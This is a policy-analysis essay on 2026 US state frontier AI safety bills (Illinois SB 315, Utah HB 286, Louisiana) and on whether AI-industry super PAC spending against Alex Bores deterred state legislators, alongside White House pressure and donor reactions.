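Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires the audits that New York had left out, on 6 July 2026, two weeks after Bores lost. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is complying with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), the same as in New York.

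The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to the law firm Akerman. Several trade groups had objected to the audits, and NetChoice asked Pritzker to veto the bill, arguing that the standards an auditor would need did not exist. The legislature made some concessions, delaying the audits from 2027 to 2028 and specifying who could carry them out, in amendments that came partly from Anthropic and Senate Republicans (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). These changes made the bill more workable but kept the audits, its main addition to the California model.

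OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", in a statement quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and said that the three states' laws were becoming a national framework in practice. This support makes Illinois a weaker test of whether the campaign against Bores deterred legislators. Illinois legislators were defying trade groups, but two of the leading developers supported the bill, including OpenAI, whose president helped pay for the campaign.

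Leading the Future does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 315, although it had named Illinois as one of its first four states. It has endorsed 18 state legislative candidates, all Republicans, in eight states other than Illinois, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Jenkins only that good AI policy was hard to make "in piecemeal fashion", state by state.

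An Illinois legislator worried about industry money had more reason to think about Meta than about Leading the Future. Jenkins cites reports that super PACs funded by Meta were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates, including in Illinois, California and Texas. By August, more than $20 million in AI money had reached state races, most of it from Meta and Google. State lawmakers may have learned from Bores's case what the industry can do, but an attack in their own races was most likely to come from a different group.

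### Utah and Louisiana: pressure from the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who used to work in sales at Google, sponsored HB 286. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children might use, a child protection plan. It would also have required them to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

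Melissa McKay, an advocate for the bill, told Axios that the memo had caused enough confusion to "doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*). She wanted the bill to pass and may have overlooked other objections to it, but the order of events supports her account. The pressure on Utah, which did not require a super PAC, led fifty Republican state lawmakers to complain to Trump.

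After the session, Fiefia said that he was not discouraged and might return with a stronger bill (Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026)). He then ran for the state Senate against a sitting Republican, Dan McCay, and made AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money part of his campaign, as Axios reported. He won the primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 on 23 June, the day Bores lost, and by late November he was senator-elect. HB 286 can't explain the whole margin, but the result shows that a Republican could annoy both the White House and the AI industry over a frontier bill and still win his party's primary for a higher office four months later.

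Louisiana is the best-documented case of legislators retreating. Route Fifty's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* found that six legislators shelved seven of nearly 20 AI bills in the spring. Two of them cited the threat to federal funds in Trump's order. Vincent Cox, a Republican who dropped two bills at the request of the governor's office, said rural Louisiana needed the broadband money: "I'm not going to jeopardize that." Jay Luneau, a Democrat, also cited the risk to the state's funding when he shelved a bill on health insurance decisions.

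The Louisiana bills that Route Fifty lists covered matters such as medical treatment, hiring and chatbots for children, and none was a frontier safety bill. They are evidence of how much the order could do by itself, on subjects far from Leading the Future's dispute with Bores. Legislators in Virginia also held back partly because of the broadband threat, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

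The threat worked in these states even though the administration had barely acted on it. The Commerce Department missed its deadline for listing the state laws it considered too burdensome, and Levy reports that by mid-June the White House had shown no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order. But the federal government had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Akerman notes that Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one.

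### What sponsors say about fear

Some sponsors do talk about feeling intimidated. In 2025 Bores founded a private Signal group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". When Axios described it in 2026, it had nine members from seven states, all Democrats, who shared bill language and compared what lobbyists were telling them. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, said the chat had made her feel less intimidated about working on bills that would bring heavy lobbying. She said that only one or two people lead on AI in most statehouses, and that they are "often going up against the biggest entities in the world".

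Her account supports part of the case for deterrence, since it confirms that the work is lonely and that industry pressure weighs on the people doing it. But she describes lobbying, and she was worried about super PACs before the attack on Bores. In September 2025 she and Fiefia responded to the launch of Leading the Future and two Meta groups with a joint statement against "steamrolling statehouses", which Jenkins (2025) quotes in *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*. The chat also shows that Bores's prominence may have helped other sponsors by giving them a colleague who could tell them what to expect.

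Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in Illinois, dismissed Trump's threat. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she told the Associated Press in Levy's report.

No state lawmaker appears to have said publicly that the attack on Bores led them to drop, weaken or delay a bill. Few would want to admit it, whereas Cox could sound responsible by saying he gave up his bills to protect his constituents' broadband. Public statements will therefore overstate the importance of the executive order and understate that of the super PAC.

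### Separating the super PAC from the executive order

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, 24 days after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. A comparison of state bills before and after the threat therefore also includes the effects of the order.

Comparing the parties helps a little in separating the effect of Trump's displeasure from that of Leading the Future. Trump's displeasure matters most to Republicans, whereas the super PAC's first target was a Democrat. If the super PAC had been the main cause of retreat, Democratic sponsors should have retreated too. But Illinois passed a frontier bill and the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter one, while bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, all Republican states, failed to become law. However, Democrats are more willing to regulate companies in any year, and the gap between the parties was small for AI laws overall.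 Brennen found that 61 per cent of states under full Republican control had passed at least one by July, compared with 69 per cent under full Democratic control.

Carson, of Public First, told Bloomberg Government that the people who "get cowed and intimidated" are often governors and speakers, who can stop a bill alone. His description fits the evidence better than the idea that sponsors were scared off. Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, the Utah memo went to the Senate majority leader, and Florida's House speaker blocked an AI bill that the state's Republican governor wanted. Even in Louisiana, some sponsors withdrew because the governor's office asked them to. These leaders could also fear a super PAC, but in the three Republican states the documented pressure came from the White House.

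Comparing sponsors who plan to run for higher office with those who don't should best separate the super PAC's effect from that of the loss of broadband money, because only the super PAC is more dangerous to a legislator with such plans. The known cases are evidence against deterrence. Bores and another member of the group chat, the California state senator Scott Wiener, were running for Congress, and Fiefia was moving up to his state's Senate. But all three were prominent on AI before they faced the voters, and would have lost much of what made them distinctive if they had dropped the subject. None of the known cases involves the kind of legislator most likely to be deterred, one who was still deciding in December 2025 whether to sponsor a first frontier bill and whether to run for Congress in a few years.

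## What politicians and donors did after the primary

In the week of the primary, Politico reported that Silicon Valley's super PACs had lost their "fear factor". Calvin of Encode told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of it. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise.

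Nearly everyone in the article has a stake in the answer. Encode campaigns for AI regulation and reprinted the article on its website. Carson had just spent about $13 million on a losing candidate and had donors to reassure. Kovacevich, who replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed", speaks for technology companies. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, was about to join OpenAI. None of them holds elected office, although the article is about what elected officials fear.

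The most useful source is an anonymous person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy, who told Politico that the group was unlikely to run the kind of negative advertising it used against Bores on another candidate. A group that relies on threats has little reason to spread that message, and the group's spending over the next four months was consistent with it.

### Leading the Future after June

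No other candidate appears to have faced a campaign like the one against Bores, though the network could have afforded another. Axios found that it had $31.5 million at the end of June. Two days after the primary, the network announced $600,000 in support of Jay Feely, a Republican in a contested House primary in Arizona, and it seems to have spent the rest of the year mostly supporting allied candidates.

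By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than Think Big had spent against Bores alone. The $7.4 million figure comes from The Intercept's study of federal filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). The final total was about $10 million, mostly spent on safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

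The exception was South Carolina, where Stan reports that the network's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including some from her primary runoff. Most of the races were in safe seats, but on either figure this contested one may have taken nearly half the money.

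Graham's defeat is poor evidence that Leading the Future's spending had become ineffective. Andrews had called Graham "Data Center Darline", so the industry's unpopularity may have hurt her. But Democrats won all over the country that night, and Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either AI network lost.

The two networks' retreat from competitive races is more telling. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the fight over Bores. A week before the general election, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres. That is a plausible reason for avoiding attention,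 though a group may also prefer safe seats because it wants good relations with the winners.

The crypto industry, whose method Leading the Future had copied, suffered a worse defeat. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 loss had helped make Fairshake's reputation, won a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of crypto spending. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which is now much reduced. State legislators who had concluded from Brown's defeat that one industry could end a career have now seen him win again.

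### The donors

Leading the Future had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they never gave the second half. In a Slack message to OpenAI staff in June, Greg Brockman wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to give more. The New York Times published the message at the end of September. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

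Brockman wrote ten days after OpenAI's statement of 1 June, almost two weeks before the vote, so he cannot have been reacting to the result. He was more likely reacting to his own employees, some of whom had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which had just advertised for Bores. Lehane was also distancing the company, telling one publication that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

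This backlash was against the attack's donors, and it did not depend on whether Manhattan voters cared. Anyone asked to fund the next attack on a state legislator now has to consider how it might hurt them at work. The effect is limited, because Andreessen Horowitz has shown no sign of similar regret. Public First's spokesman told The Intercept that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away", but Brockman is the only large donor known to have stopped giving.

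OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, presented the remark as an admission. InoSMI's Russian reprint of the interview, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), described it in a headline as criticism of the industry, which seems more accurate because OpenAI was by then keeping its distance from the main super PAC. AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), and they had few victories to point to. Even if Altman was right that the money was failing to win elections or public sympathy, he may not have known whether it had led state legislators to quietly drop bills.

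### Other sponsors of state AI laws

Leading the Future does not appear to have spent anything against Scott Wiener, the obvious next target, when he ran for Nancy Pelosi's open House seat in San Francisco in 2026. He won in November. As a California state senator, Wiener wrote SB 1047, the frontier safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and later SB 53, the law New York copied.

One likely reason is that beating Wiener would have achieved nothing. His opponent was Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, and Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*, reports that they differed over how to regulate the industry rather than whether to. Leading the Future had already faced the same problem with Lasher, who also supported regulation.

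Public First Action put more than $3 million in AI money behind Wiener, and Chan used this to question his independence in a debate (Zhou 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Schlossberg had made a similar argument against Bores. Wiener answered that the group supported him because he had been the first lawmaker in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation (Newsroom America 2026, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*). He now wants a seat on a select committee on AI if House Democrats create one, and he opposes broad preemption of state laws.

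Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state representative who helped sponsor the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination, also won election to Congress, unseating the Republican Gabe Evans. Carson had named Colorado as a place where he would welcome another expensive fight, but the only AI spending White lists in the race came from groups that wanted Rutinel to win.

| Candidate | State AI bill | Race in 2026 | Known AI super PAC or nonprofit money | Outcome |
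|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Main sponsor, RAISE Act | US House, New York | $8.16 million against, at least $13 million for | Lost primary |
| Micah Lasher | Co-sponsor, RAISE Act | US House, New York | None for him | Won primary |
| Scott Wiener | Author, SB 1047 and SB 53 | US House, California | More than $3 million for | Won |
| Manny Rutinel | Co-sponsor, Colorado's 2024 law | US House, Colorado | $977,000 for, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
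| Doug Fiefia | Sponsor, Utah's HB 286 | Utah Senate | None known | Won |

Bores was the only one of the five candidates whom Leading the Future attacked, and the only one who lost, which nervous legislators will notice. But the other four include the author of the country's first frontier AI law, so sponsoring a bill is clearly not enough to provoke an attack. Bores's case was unusual because he ran for an open seat in a crowded field and had worked for a company that Democrats dislike.

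### Money in state races

When Leading the Future endorsed its slate of state legislative candidates in April 2026, Moffatt said that states "play a critical role in getting this right", which is hard to reconcile with the network's argument for leaving AI to the federal government. The larger sums went to candidates for governor. Jenkins reports that the network pledged $5 million for Byron Donalds in Florida and spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, the president of the Kansas Senate, who won the Republican nomination. That looks like a sensible use of money for a group that wants fewer AI bills, since governors and legislative leaders were the ones who stopped such bills in 2026.

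Public First ran ads for Donalds as well, praising his apparent opposition to preemption. Both networks wanted the likely winner to owe them something.

There is no public sign that Leading the Future attacked a state legislator who was running for re-election. Meta and Google remained the bigger spenders in state legislative races. Together they created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for candidates to the California legislature. The Tech Oversight Project collected more than 175 ads by AI-funded groups in federal and state races, and its researchers told Jenkins that most of them do not discuss AI. The Palantir ads had taken the same approach. This makes the threat hard to assess from outside, because a legislator can lose to many ads about crime or taxes without voters learning who paid for them or why.

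### Reasons to stay cautious

Bores has said that Democratic leaders advised candidates to avoid talking about AI, but no candidate or party official appears to have confirmed this publicly. If true, it would be the best evidence yet that Leading the Future's threat was working, since party leaders can keep many candidates quiet at once. But leaders might have given that advice for other reasons, such as because the party was divided over data centres or because they believed voters cared more about prices.

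They would have had some evidence for that belief. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters, and the issue ranked low in the Blue Rose Research survey. Voters can tell pollsters they strongly favour AI safety and still never base their vote on it. A frontier safety bill therefore brings a legislator few votes, so even a small chance of an $8 million attack may be enough to deter them from backing one.

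Financial support can also deter politicians, though less visibly than attacks. White says crypto and AI groups give relatively small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway, partly to buy or reward loyalty. A member of Congress who has received such help may go easy on the donor without being threatened. In April, The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) urged five House Democrats whom Leading the Future had endorsed, including Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, to reject the endorsement.

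Gomez's case also shows the risk of such help. His challenger, Angela Gonzales-Torres, signed a pledge to refuse Leading the Future's money. White still listed their race as too close to call the morning after the election.

### Politicians who took up the subject

The pledge came from the organisers of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, who say they brought together more than 50 groups behind it. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York among the signatories. They gave up very little by signing, since Leading the Future was unlikely to offer Markey, for example, any support. Still, people frightened of a super PAC do not usually volunteer to denounce it by name, and Ryan wrote that its donors were trying "to silence us".

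Voters were receptive to this message by the autumn. In a Data for Progress poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. The Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and the figure applies only to voters who know about the money. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is firmer evidence. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise treats data centres as the AI issue that swayed voters.

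This helps candidates who campaign on AI more than it helps frontier safety bills. A state legislator can now take a popular position by running against data centres, electricity prices and tech billionaires. Requiring audits of a few companies' most advanced models has far fewer supporters. A legislator who was afraid of the industry could switch from audits to data centres and appear braver as a result.

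Bores kept working on AI after his defeat. On 15 September he launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that aims to help organisations Democrats already trust develop their own AI agendas. It works in 11 battleground states, has raised $10 million and wants to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores told Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Another 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. All of them were Democrats.

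Few first-time congressional candidates who lose a primary get calls from members of Congress. The super PAC's attack partly explains the calls, though Coxon's resignation evidently did more to prompt them. The calls are also hard to reconcile with Bores's claim about Democratic leaders, unless politicians were asking in private about a subject they had been told to avoid in public.

### A threat and a promise

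Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were sending politicians a message. Leading the Future was warning that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to support anyone who led such a push.

A threat like this works only if people believe it. Leading the Future spent $8 million to make its threat believable once. It did not run another campaign of that size, though it finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more. Kovacevich himself found it "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon". A smaller battle took place in North Carolina, where Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping the Republican Laurie Buckhout win a House primary. The Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her, and she lost.

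Public First's promise looks even harder to keep at the scale of the Bores race. At the end of June its three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them, a sixth of what the network had just spent on Bores and a fifteenth of what Leading the Future had in the bank. Its nonprofit has much more money and announced in June that it had raised $80 million. But Anthropic's gifts, which totaled $40 million by August, cannot pay for election spending. In July the network announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress. That is about $1.25 million each, roughly a tenth of what it spent on Bores.

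All of those beneficiaries were in Congress, as Bores and Wiener hoped to be. A state legislator defending an ordinary seat would need far less money. A few hundred thousand dollars is a lot in most legislative districts, and Public First could afford that many times over. Getting Public First's attention would be harder. Bores had written a famous bill, lived in the country's media capital and had a super PAC announce its attack on him seven months before the vote. A less prominent legislator, such as a second-term state senator in Nebraska, might not learn about the ads until October, when they were already on television.
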